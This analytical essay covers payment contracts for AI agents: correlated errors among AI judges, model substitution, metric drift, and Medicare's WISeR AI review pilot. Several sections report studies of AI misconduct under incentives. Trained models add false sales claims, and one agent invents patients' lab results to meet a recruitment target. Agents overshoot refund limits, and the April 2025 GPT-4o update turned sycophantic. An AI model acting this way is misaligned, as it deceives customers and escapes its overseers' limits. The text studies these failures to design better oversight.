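Under this rule, several cheap, mediocre checks can beat one good one. Three checks that each cost 10 cents and catch half of false claims will together miss 12.5% of them, for 30 cents. A single 40-cent check that catches 80% will miss 20%. But if each of the three also flags 5% of honest claims, together they flag about 14%, so flagged claims should go to a person for review rather than be refused automatically.

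The bound fails when the checks share a flaw. Suppose the store has three AI models read each transcript, and each catches half of all false claims. In a fifth of the false claims, the answer is polite and plausible, and no model can tell from the transcript that it is wrong. The three models together then miss about 24% of false claims instead of 12.5%. Ten models would still miss 20%, although the formula gives 0.1%.

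#### How independent AI judges are

AI judges do share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models on about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one item would have fooled all nine, but 51 did. The paper estimates the number of independent votes the panel was worth from *φ*, the average correlation between two judges' errors:

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*φ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

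However large *K* becomes, this can't exceed 1/*φ*, or about 2.6 votes. More judges of the same kind would be nearly worthless.

Using models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a substantially higher correlation between models from the same company. The second paper also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of AI judge.

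*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports more hopeful results. Three leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic shared on average only 16.1% of their errors on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. On coding, OpenAI's model was too strict and treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. But these figures don't show that the judges were independent, because two unrelated judges that were each wrong on 10% of items would share only about 5% of their combined errors.

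Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that having AI check AI can create false confidence, because the amount of checked work looks adequate while errors the AIs share go undetected. Their argument is theoretical, but the nine-judge result fits it. The store would gain more from a check that uses different evidence, such as the delivery scan, than from a fourth model reading the same transcript.

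Su acknowledges that independence also fails if the agent can influence which check it gets. If the store sends only conversations of ten or more messages to a human reviewer, an agent can avoid review by stopping at nine.

### Who should judge

The supplier's AI can judge every conversation within seconds at very little cost, but the supplier earns more when its AI judges leniently. If the judge and the agent use the same underlying model, they may also make the same mistakes.

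The buyer has the order and refund records, but it saves money with every claim it rejects. The two sides can test the buyer's reviewers by mixing in claims they have already agreed should be accepted or rejected. If the reviewers reject 8% of the claims that should be accepted, the supplier has grounds to contest the audit.

The *end user* knows best whether the sofa arrived and has no stake in the fee. But many users will not reply, and some are poor judges of the answer they got. A patient, for example, may not know that medical advice was wrong.

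A *third party* has less reason to favor either side, but costs too much to settle disputes over 60 cents. Using one becomes affordable when the two sides dispute only claims in the audited sample. Each of the store's 400 audited claims represents 22.5 claims on the invoice, so a decision about one changes the bill by $13.50.

The store could let the supplier's AI propose claims, reject any that the store's records contradict, and audit a random sample of the rest. An outside reviewer would rule on contested cases in the sample, and the losing side would pay for the review. This would not protect people outside the contract. Catalini and colleagues argue that companies check too little when others bear most of the harm from an AI's mistakes. For example, a landlord and its supplier may both be content with a tenant-screening agent that wrongly rejects applicants. In such cases, an outside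 body should set the amount of checking as well as settle disputes.

### Whether the supplier runs the model it promised

The store's contract names the version of the agent that won the trial. The supplier could still save money by sending requests to a cheaper model, or to a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways to detect such substitutions.

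One method is to train a classifier to recognize a model by its writing. Earlier research reported about 98% accuracy in telling different models apart, and about 80% for larger and smaller models of the same family. When Cai and colleagues tried it on quantized copies of four models, accuracy was around 50%, no better than chance.

Asking a model what it is also works poorly. The answers usually identified the model's family and developer but were unreliable about its size and whether it was quantized. A hidden instruction could often make a model identify itself as a different one.

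Buyers get stronger evidence from log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word it wrote. But in March 2025 several providers, including Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service, did not provide them. A dishonest provider can also recognize test questions and send only those to the real model.

Partial swaps are the hardest to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that a provider can save money by swapping the model on a small share of requests, which leaves most answers unchanged. An honest provider may also look dishonest because it uses a different randomness setting or adds its own instructions. Many tests compare the service with a trusted copy of the model, which a buyer of a closed model rarely has. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) adds that outside auditors usually see only a fixed interface and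 can't control how the model produces its answers.

The store would struggle to detect a partial swap from its results. If the supplier sends 10% of conversations to a model that solves 50% of them instead of 60%, the overall rate falls by one percentage point. For an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the store would need about 37,600 conversations from before the swap and as many from after it, or 15 months of traffic in all. The loss is also modest, at 50 more unsolved cases a month, or $300 of staff time.

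Records are more useful here than sophisticated tests. The contract can let an auditor compare the model developer's bills to the supplier with the number of conversations the supplier handled. Cai and colleagues also suggest trusted execution environments, secure hardware that can prove which model ran, but these work only if providers adopt them.

### Keeping the scoring weights secret

Even a supplier that makes no false claims can focus on whatever pays best and neglect the rest. A buyer can discourage this by hiding how much each measure will count during the work, just as it can use hidden tests when choosing a supplier.

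Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a buyer that wants balanced effort on two tasks when only the supplier knows which task is easier for it. They prove that no published linear payment formula, or menu of such formulas, gets both kinds of supplier to work on both tasks. They propose that the buyer write two formulas, each favoring a different task, and commit to choosing between them at random. The supplier learns which one applies only after doing the work.

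Suppose the furniture store's supplier has 100 units of effort to divide between solving cases and making quick handoffs to staff. One formula pays $30 per unit for solving and $10 for handoffs, and the other reverses the rates. A supplier that only solves cases will earn $3,000 under the first formula or $1,000 under the second. One that divides its effort equally will earn $2,000 under both. Both strategies average $2,000 across the two formulas, so a supplier that dislikes risk will choose the even split.

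The method raises the buyer's costs, because a supplier that faces more risk will want higher pay. Ederer and colleagues find that secrecy works best when the supplier is strongly averse to risk, the tasks cost it nearly the same, the buyer badly needs both, and the measurement errors are small or highly correlated. A published formula is better if the supplier has no private knowledge or cares little about risk. This is a serious limitation for buyers of AI, because a supplier with 500 customers that each make their own draw will hardly notice the risk on one contract.

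The store would also need to draw new secret values for each period. If the formula consists of a fixed sum and two weights, a supplier can usually calculate all three from three invoices.

A supplier can reasonably object that secret weights are unfair, since it doesn't know what it will earn and the buyer might pick the cheaper formula afterwards. The contract can remove the second problem by listing both formulas and binding the buyer to a random draw between them, which can be based on a public lottery number. In the theory, a buyer that chooses freely after seeing the results does at least as well as one that commits to a draw, but few suppliers would trust that buyer to measure the results honestly.

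Ederer and colleagues cite a comparison between suppliers that don't know which pay formula will apply and students who know an exam's syllabus but not its questions. The comparison holds for a supplier that can prepare evenly across tasks, because it earns $2,000 whichever formula is drawn. It is weaker for a supplier that is good at only one task, because its pay would depend on luck. The store should tell such a supplier about the draw before it bids.

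A milder version is to publish every weight but measure only some tasks. The store could list six companion measures and check two at random each quarter. Ederer and colleagues find that rewarding a random subset of tasks also encourages balanced effort, and it requires less measurement.

### When the metric drifts

Even if every claim is true, a metric can become misleading through drift, an unintended change over time in what it measures. In the following example, a retailer's agent handles 1,000 conversations a month, and the number of easy ones grows from 500 to 800.

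| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases solved | 400 of 500 (80%) | 600 of 800 (75%) |
| Hard cases solved | 200 of 500 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| All cases solved | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 660 of 1,000 (66%) |

The resolution rate has risen by six percentage points, although the agent has become worse at both kinds of case. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. At January's success rates, the easier mix alone would have raised the resolution rate to 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72%, but the agent's decline lowered it by six points. At $1.20 per resolution, the retailer pays $792 instead of $720 for a worse agent.

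This could have happened without anyone planning it. The retailer may have removed the tracking page from its website, so more people now ask the agent where their parcel is. But the figures would look the same if the supplier were quietly sending hard cases to the retailer's staff before they are counted.

#### Fixed case weights

The retailer can remove the effect of the mix by giving each type of case the weight it had in January. June's rate is then

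0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 30 = 52.5%,

a fall of 7.5 points. The weights should match the types of case the retailer cares about, and it should sort cases by facts known at the start, such as whether the parcel is already late. If the supplier assigns the labels, it can call an easy case hard. Small groups also give noisy results. With only 200 hard cases in June, the ten-point fall among them has a margin of error of nearly eight points.

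The retailer can apply the same idea to the invoice by paying different prices for easy and hard resolutions. If it pays $0.80 for an easy one and $2.00 for a hard one, January still costs $720, but June costs only $600. Separate prices also give the supplier more reason to work on hard cases.

#### Frozen reference cases

The retailer can also keep perhaps 200 past cases with agreed answers and test the agent on them every month. Because the cases stay the same, a clear change in the score must come from the agent. The retailer should disguise the cases as ordinary conversations so that the supplier can't give them special treatment.

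If an AI judge decides which conversations count, the retailer also needs a fixed set of transcripts to retest the judge on. Suppose the judge approved 120 of 200 transcripts in January and approves 134 of the same ones in June. The transcripts have not changed, so the judge has become more lenient, perhaps because its maker updated the model.

The combination of measures can point to a cause.

| Recorded rate | Rate at fixed weights | Agent's score on reference cases | Likely explanation |
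|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Steady | Steady | The cases are easier |
| Up | Down | Down | Easier cases are hiding a worse agent |
| Up | Up | Steady | The count is looser, or cases within each group are easier |
| Down | Down | Steady | Customers have new problems that the reference cases lack |

Su recommends that the buyer verify the results of some tasks but never use those results to decide rewards. The retailer could check the outcomes of 200 random customers a month without tying payment to them. If the metric it pays for keeps rising while the results of these checks stay level, the supplier has probably found a way to raise the count without solving more problems.

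#### Scheduled revision

Even a good definition needs correcting as products, policies and customers change. If the contract sets a review every six months, neither side can demand a change only when the results are unfavorable to it.

At each review, the two sides should apply the old and new definitions to the same quarter's cases. Suppose the furniture store tightens its definition and the count falls from 3,000 a month to 2,700 for the same work. Raising the fee from 60 cents to about 67 cents keeps the supplier's income the same, so the supplier has less reason to resist the correction. The store should also replace about a quarter of its reference cases at each review, since some will no longer match its policies and the supplier may have learned others. It can use the cases it keeps to compare scores from before and after the change.

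## Foreseeing what suppliers will build

When many buyers pay according to the same metric, suppliers design their next products to score higher on it. Audits and revisions protect a buyer from problems with the product it already has. If the buyer can also predict how suppliers will change their products, it can correct the metric before signing a contract.

### How a metric changes the product

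The most direct way for a supplier to improve its measured results is to train a model to produce more of whatever the metric counts. *Learning to Sell* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters, trained to increase its profit as a seller in simulated markets. It earned more in those markets than general-purpose models with over a trillion parameters.

Suppliers can also change the product around the model, for example by adjusting how soon the agent offers to transfer the customer to a human or how it words its last message. These changes cost less than training. Over time, the metric also affects budgets, because a supplier moves its engineers to work that raises revenue and, as in the multitask model, away from work that buyers can't measure.

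The metric also affects which suppliers survive. In the earlier comparison, Vendor A counts 700 of 1,000 conversations as resolved and solves 420, while Vendor B counts 500 and solves 475. If both charge 99 cents per counted resolution and spend 40 cents on each conversation, Vendor A makes $293 and Vendor B makes $95, so the vendor that solves fewer problems has about three times as much to spend on growth. If buyers paid the 99 cents only for solved conversations, A would make about $16 and B about $70.

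### When the supplier pays for failure

Payment by results can also push suppliers to make useful improvements. When Intercom was reportedly charging $0.99 for Fin resolutions that cost it $1.21, it could have broken even by resolving 22% more conversations at the same computing cost per conversation, for example by raising its resolution rate from 50% to 61%. Counting resolutions more loosely would also have closed the gap, so the benefit depends on an accurate metric.

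Guarantees can also help. In simulated online markets, *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compared a reputation system with and without a warrant, a form of guarantee. Sellers made more profit and buyers did better with the warrant under all three kinds of economic pressure tested. The warrant only partly reduced deception, and it was least effective during price wars, when honest sellers had the thinnest margins.

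Buyers could also reward traits that developers neglect. Developers have strong commercial reasons to measure what their models can do, but less reason to publish how often a model flatters users, cheats or hides a failure, since those rates may expose a conflict between their interests and their customers'. If outsiders publish the rates, as Gray Swan does for cheating, buyers can avoid the worst models and developers have a number to improve. This works only if buyers act on the figures and models behave the same way when nobody is testing them.

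### Training on an audience's approval

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train models to win approval. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two versions of each item. GPT-4o mini then simulated twenty people from short biographies, who each commented on both versions and chose one.

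El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, it also learns to predict the audience's comments, which may help it learn why one version won. Each trained model then competed with its untrained original on 1,024 new items, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback.

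| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

False content rose in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention a material.

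The paper's summary gives more striking figures: 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Only the last pair comes from a single training run. The 6.3% comes from a run in which misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, and the 4.9% from one in which disinformation rose by 26.2%. The percentages also make some small changes look large. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about three extra pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase in Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation, from about 17 to 49.

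The effect also depended on the audience. When El and Zou defined the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populist language still rose on average. Election disinformation did not rise, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

A simulated audience never receives the watch case, so it can't discover that the case isn't silicone. El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to the simulation. But these people didn't receive the products either. The experiment is therefore a fair model of a fee owed when a customer clicks "buy", but a poor model of a fee the supplier loses if the customer returns the product.

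### Later experiments with sellers

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) later found related effects. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, they trained Qwen3-8B to haggle over cheap groceries and household goods, rewarding it for its share of the gains from trade. An AI judge rated the model's honesty from 0 to 4. The rating fell by 0.35 when the model learned to buy and by up to 0.72 when it learned to sell. One trained seller pushed the average price above the most the buyer should have paid.

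An agent can start to exaggerate without any training. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built two markets, each with ten real tools for collecting data from Amazon or Instagram. An AI seller rewrote each tool's description over 19 rounds, with the sole instruction to get the tool selected more often. AI buyers chose tools from the descriptions alone. The researchers had already run every tool on every target, so they knew which tools could answer each question.

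When acting as sellers, all five models tested added claims that their tools could not meet. With four of the models, buyers still got answers about as often as before. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied one another until the descriptions were nearly alike, and buyers mostly took whichever tool came first in the list. Their success on Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% they would have got by choosing at random. Adding one sentence that asked for accurate claims made Gemini's exaggeration mild. Telling Gemini that revenue depended entirely on being selected made the exaggeration worse.

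The incentive was the same for all five models, so a buyer can't predict the damage from the payment rule alone. The developer's choices also matter, as a field trial of a sales agent called Javo suggests. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% across 85 websites, compared with having no agent. Auditors found unsupported claims in only 0.15% of its messages, and customers returned no more goods than before. Javo's training rewarded progress toward a sale, but it also included 34,000 examples of limits, such as not inventing discounts. A filter also checked prices and policies before customers saw them. Without the examples of limits, the model scored slightly higher on a sales benchmark (7.13 against 7.01), so a buyer who looked only at sales scores would have preferred it, but it scored much lower on a test of following store policy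 (58% against 73%).

Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo, and nobody reviewed the trial independently. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Javo reportedly earned 16.9% more revenue per visitor than a GPT-5.2 agent in an identical chat window. But only 8% of visitors used the chat, and Javo's conversion rate among them was 21.6% higher. Unless Javo's customers also placed much larger orders, that 8% would have to account for nearly 80% of revenue.

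### Breaking rules to reach a target

An agent may also find its own way to meet a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models 40 simulated jobs in which a performance target conflicted with legal, ethical or safety rules. In one job, an AI recruiter for a clinical trial had to invite 50 eligible patients, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. MiniMax M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' lab results as errors and replaced them with invented ones.

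A panel of AI judges rated each run. Deliberate violations ranged from 0.0% of runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 models had rates of 25% or more. When later asked to judge their own violations, the models called 83% of them unethical, so ignorance of the rules explains few of the violations.

One version of each job ordered the model to reach the target, and the other mentioned only the benefit of reaching it, for example that a pass would give a paper a good chance of acceptance. In the 473 pairs of completed runs, models broke the rules 34% of the time when ordered to reach the target and 29% of the time when told only the benefit. GPT-5.5 broke them more often when told only the benefit (25.0% against 17.5%), but with 40 runs of each version the difference could be due to chance. Telling an agent which number brings in money could therefore be enough to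 make it cheat, even if the supplier never tells it to.

Newer models were not reliably safer. The rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The changes in seven other model families were too small to distinguish from chance. Gray Swan's December results show a similarly wide spread among models released since then.

Li and colleagues deliberately left loopholes in the simulated systems, so these rates do not predict how often agents break rules in ordinary work. The rates also do not measure how many violations the targets caused, because every version of the jobs included the target.

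*EAIR* (2026) compared mild and strong pressure in simulated customer service. The agents, based on ten models, were allowed to pay customers up to $40 in total compensation per quarter, and each agent could approve up to $20 alone. Stronger pressure to meet service targets raised the average payout from $62.83 to $71.96, but the success rate stayed at 7.3%. The total exceeded the $40 limit in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those, several agents had each made payments within their own limits. The furniture store should therefore enforce a limit on the total refund for each order in its payment system, instead of relying on the agent's instructions.

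In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated market of coffee businesses, agents that simply maximized net income showed no misconduct. This mildly supports paying a steady rate per result instead of setting a hard target.

### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

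The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the users' reaction. It completed the release on April 25, recognized the problem by April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

This case is stronger evidence than a simulation because it involved a real product and real users. The ratings' contribution is still uncertain, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI was also not being paid for good ratings. If it had been, it would have lost income by withdrawing an update that users liked.

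The episode also supports the case for measuring behavior. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when user ratings are good.

### Whether a shared leaderboard makes models alike

If all buyers consult the same leaderboard, developers might end up building the same model. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, study this with a game in which each developer divides its investment among abilities such as coding and writing. Developer *i*'s payoff is its average, over all rivals *j*, of

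Σ *w*<sub>k</sub> σ(θ<sub>ik</sub> − θ<sub>jk</sub>),

minus the cost of its investment. Here θ<sub>ik</sub> is the developer's level of ability *k*, *w*<sub>k</sub> is the weight the leaderboard gives that ability, and σ converts a lead over a rival into a chance of winning.

If all developers turn money into ability in the same way, the game has an equilibrium in which they all make the same investments and build models that are equally good at the same things. Differences between developers can prevent this. In one of Raman and colleagues' examples, one developer is four times as productive as its rival in the first ability, and the rival is four times as productive in the second, so each invests only in the ability it is better at. Developers gain nothing from an ability that the leaderboard leaves out, as with a fixed, published test.

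Raman and colleagues compared these predictions with Arena scores from March 2024 to September 2026. Overall performance did converge. From July 2024, the gap between the first and tenth models shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66%. The further a developer trailed the leader in a category, the more its next models improved there, by about 4.8 extra points for every ten points behind. But the models did not all develop the same strengths. Cohere's, for instance, stayed relatively strong in creative writing.

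The data don't show that the leaderboard caused any of this, since developers also learn from one another and compete for the same customers. The data also cover only eight categories that Arena scores, so they can't show whether all developers neglect the same unmeasured traits. Smaller gaps at the top make the overall rank less useful to a buyer and the scores for the buyer's own kind of work more useful.

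### Christiano's argument about measurable goals

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued more broadly in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A company can try thousands of messages to find out which ones persuade people to buy, but it can't learn in the same way which ones help people decide whether they need the product. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap because it works best where feedback is quick and clear.

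Companies and governments would then become very good at raising stand-ins such as profit or reported satisfaction, and less and less of their effort would serve what people want. At first, people would notice the problem and correct the measures. As the systems grew more complex, people would no longer understand them well enough to judge the corrections, so they would have to choose corrections by measured results too. Eventually human judgment would have little influence on where society was heading.

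The economist Robin Hanson replied the same year that research on principals and agents gives no reason to expect such losses to grow sharply as agents become more capable. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed that research in 2020 and concluded that it does not contradict Christiano's story but is not very informative about it, partly because economists rarely model agents far more capable than the people who hire them.

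Another possible reply is that AI makes measurement cheaper too. A store can now have a model read every conversation and match it with delivery records, which would once have cost too much to be worthwhile. But cheaper checks do little about the errors that AI judges share.

The disagreement is largely about whether people can keep correcting their measures fast enough. The US Department of Labor kept finding new loopholes in its job-training metrics, but it could understand each one and respond. OpenAI reversed its update within days because people can recognize flattery. Christiano worries about failures that people can't recognize. His argument hardly applies to the furniture store's contract, because a customer knows whether a sofa has arrived. It matters more for tutoring, medical advice or research, where a buyer may be satisfied for years with work that isn't helping.

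### Predicting the cheapest way to raise a metric

Suppose the furniture store is considering a new metric that would pay the supplier $1 each time a customer rates a conversation four or five stars. The store can look for trouble in advance as follows.

1. *List what the supplier controls.* This includes the model, its instructions, the timing of the survey, the choice of customers who receive it, and anything the agent can promise or give away.

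2. *Estimate what each change would earn.* The store needs only rough figures. These are invented, and apply to 1,000 conversations.

| Change | Extra good ratings | Supplier's cost | Supplier's gain | Extra cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send reminders to happy customers only | 120 | $10 | $110 | 0 |
| Give annoyed customers a $20 voucher from the store | 100 | $5 | $95 | 0 |
| Promise an earlier delivery than the schedule shows | 80 | $5 | $75 | 0 |
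| Use a stronger model | 40 | $50 | −$10 | 100 |

The top row shows the store's best prediction of what the supplier will do. The only change that helps customers would cost the supplier money.

3. *Change the metric and estimate again.* The store could survey a random sample of all customers a week after the promised delivery date, pay $1 for each satisfied customer the sample represents, and deduct the cost of vouchers. Selective reminders would then earn nothing, and false promises would lose money. If the stronger model's 100 extra solved cases produced 80 more satisfied customers, the supplier would gain $80 for its $50.

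4. *Pay an AI agent to game it.* Tang and colleagues' experiment provides a template. The store gives a model the payment rule, the support agent's instructions and accurate delivery records, and tells it to raise the fee. It says nothing about honesty. The model rewrites the instructions over ten rounds, and after each one the support agent handles the same 200 past cases, with employees or another model playing the customers. The store records the fee, the number of cases solved and the number of statements that the delivery records contradict. It should repeat the test with several models, once with an added request for accuracy and once with a warning that the supplier's income depends on the result. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that tests without such pressure do not predict how reliable agents will be when rules and goals conflict.

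5. *Imitate training.* The store can copy the selection step of rejection fine-tuning without training anything. It has the agent write ten answers to each of 200 past questions and keeps the one that simulated customers rate highest. If 2% of all the answers contain a false promise but 8% of the winners do, training on these ratings would probably teach the agent to make false promises.

6. *Decide beforehand what counts as failure.* For example, the store could reject any metric whose fee rises by more than 10% in the test while the number of solved cases stays level. It would then return to the third step.

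The test agent can change only what the store lets it change, so the test can miss business decisions such as seeking out easier customers. The list from the first step should still cover such decisions. As in the trial of suppliers, finding no failures does not rule out rare ones.

The store should keep counting contradicted statements after it signs a contract. In the worst markets Tang and colleagues studied, unsupported claims rose above the level in the milder markets within the first three rewrites, and by the round when buyers' success began to fall.

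## A contract examined in full: Medicare's AI reviewers

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, is a Medicare pilot in which six technology companies use AI to review requests for selected treatments. Each time a company refuses a request, it earns a share of what Medicare is assumed to save. The pilot began on January 1, 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one company in each state. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, plans to continue it through 2031.

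CMS wants less unnecessary treatment, with no loss of treatment that patients need. The metric is a refusal that nobody overturns. The listed treatments include steroid injections into the spine for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for wounds that will not heal. About 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of them in 2024, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF.

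A doctor can ask for approval in advance (prior authorization) or treat the patient first and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The company should normally answer a request within three days. AI may approve a request by itself, but a clinician must review every refusal. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times. If the doctor gives the treatment anyway, Medicare denies the claim, and the doctor or patient can then appeal.

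### How the fee works

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the fee for a refused request, which amounts to

fee = *B* × (1 − *d*) × 0.25 × *q*.

*B* is the regional benchmark. CMS takes visits in the state over the previous 12 months that included the treatment and averages what Medicare paid for them at current prices, excluding the patient's share. CMS needs an average because a refused request doesn't produce a bill.

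The discount, *d*, is the share of claims for that treatment that Medicare's regular contractors in the state rejected as medically unnecessary in 2025. It represents savings Medicare would have made without the pilot. The 0.25 is the payment rate, and *q* is a quality adjustment of 100%, 95% or 90%. When a doctor treats first and the company rejects the claim, CMS uses that claim's amount instead of the benchmark.

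The table shows worked examples for two treatments. The stimulator's benchmark is KFF's national average for such services in 2024, and the injection's benchmark is invented. The 3% discount comes from an illustration in CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025).

| | Nerve stimulator | Spinal injection |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (assumed) | $17,200 | $500 |
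| After a 3% discount | $16,684 | $485 |
| Fee with the top quality score | $4,171 | $121 |
| Fee with the bottom quality score | $3,754 | $109 |

Reports differ on the company's share. CCAGW (2026), a taxpayers' lobby group, puts it at 10 to 20% of the savings, while the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered puts it at up to 25%. The request for applications gave no percentage. The participant guide gives a single rate of 25% for every treatment and state. The guide reflects an amendment to the companies' agreements that changed the payment method in December 2025, so the lower range may describe earlier terms. The signed agreements take precedence if they differ from the guide.

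With a 3% discount, the company gets between 21.8% and 24.3% of the benchmark. Its share would fall below 20% only if Medicare had already been rejecting at least 11% of claims for that treatment.

The discount is a crude estimate of the counterfactual. It doesn't allow for patients who would have changed their minds, or for what Medicare spends on an operation after a company refuses an injection. The fee also doesn't reward a company for what Medicare saves when doctors learn the coverage rules and stop asking for needless treatments, because the company then has nothing to refuse. CMS requires the companies to teach doctors those rules, but a company that does this well reduces its own income.

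### What each safeguard blocks

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that several safeguards discourage wrong refusals.

*Clinician review* prevents a company from refusing thousands of requests that no person has read. But the clinician works for the company that earns the fee. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports critics' concern that busy clinicians often defer to the AI. The review also does little to prevent refusals over paperwork. A company may refuse a request for technical errors or too little documentation, and the guide's payment criteria make no exception for such refusals. The clinician can truthfully confirm that the file does not prove the patient qualifies, even if the patient does qualify.

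*One payment per patient and service* prevents a company from refusing the same request repeatedly and billing each time. CMS adds that the company bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission, so it has a reason to decide correctly the first time. However, the guide applies the limit only to requests from the same doctor or clinic within 120 days. If a refused patient tries a second clinic, or the first clinic asks again after 120 days, the company can be paid for another refusal.

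Audits and quality scores can catch late answers and refusals that contradict the coverage rules. But the automatic penalty for the lowest score is only a 10% cut in payment. A company that got that score by raising the number of refusals it is paid for by 20% would still earn 8% more than before (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). CMS can also withhold payments or remove a company from the pilot. Those threats are much stronger, but they work only if CMS finds the errors and is willing to act.

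*Loss of payment* penalizes the company for wrong refusals that doctors contest. CMS pays nothing for a refusal that the company reverses on resubmission within 120 days or that a claims appeal overturns, and it takes back any fee it has already paid. As with other clawbacks, the company keeps the fee for every wrong refusal that nobody contests. Appeals are also hard to bring, because the right to appeal begins only when Medicare denies a claim. The doctor must first provide a treatment that Medicare has signaled it will not pay for, and few clinics or patients are likely to take that risk with a $17,200 implant.

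CMS also planned to exempt some doctors from review, starting in Washington in July. To qualify, a doctor needs at least ten requests and a 90% approval rate, according to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). The exemption spares good doctors the paperwork, but the company that decides whether to approve their requests would lose their business if they qualified. A doctor with ten requests would miss the exemption if the company refused two.

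### When nobody contests a refusal

Suppose a patient qualifies for a nerve stimulator, but the clinic leaves a test result out of the request. The company refuses the request. The clinic is short of staff and never resubmits it, and the patient keeps taking painkillers. CMS waits at least 120 days after the end of the quarter, then looks for a later approval or a successful appeal. It finds neither, so the company keeps a fee of $4,171.

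CMS requires the company to suggest suitable alternatives after a refusal, but the fee doesn't depend on whether the patient gets one. In the payment records, a patient who is refused an implant and gets no alternative looks the same as one who never needed the implant. The same problem arises with the support agents described earlier when a customer closes the chat window.

The size of the incentive depends on how often doctors get wrong refusals reversed. Leaving aside CMS's audits, the earlier formula for false claims applies, with the chance of a reversal as the chance of detection and the cost of a second review as the penalty. If doctors get half of all wrong refusals reversed and a review costs $100, a wrong refusal earns the company an average of about $2,036 for the stimulator and $11 for the injection. Wrong refusals become unprofitable once 55% are reversed for the injection and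 nearly 98% for the stimulator. CMS's argument that resubmissions keep companies accurate is therefore plausible for cheap treatments and weak for expensive ones.

### The first months

CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, which opposes the pilot. Morgan Lewis' *CMS Is Getting WISeR About Medicare Waste* (2025), a law firm's briefing, compares the companies' fee with the one in Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractor program, which doctors and hospitals have long criticized for aggressive denials.

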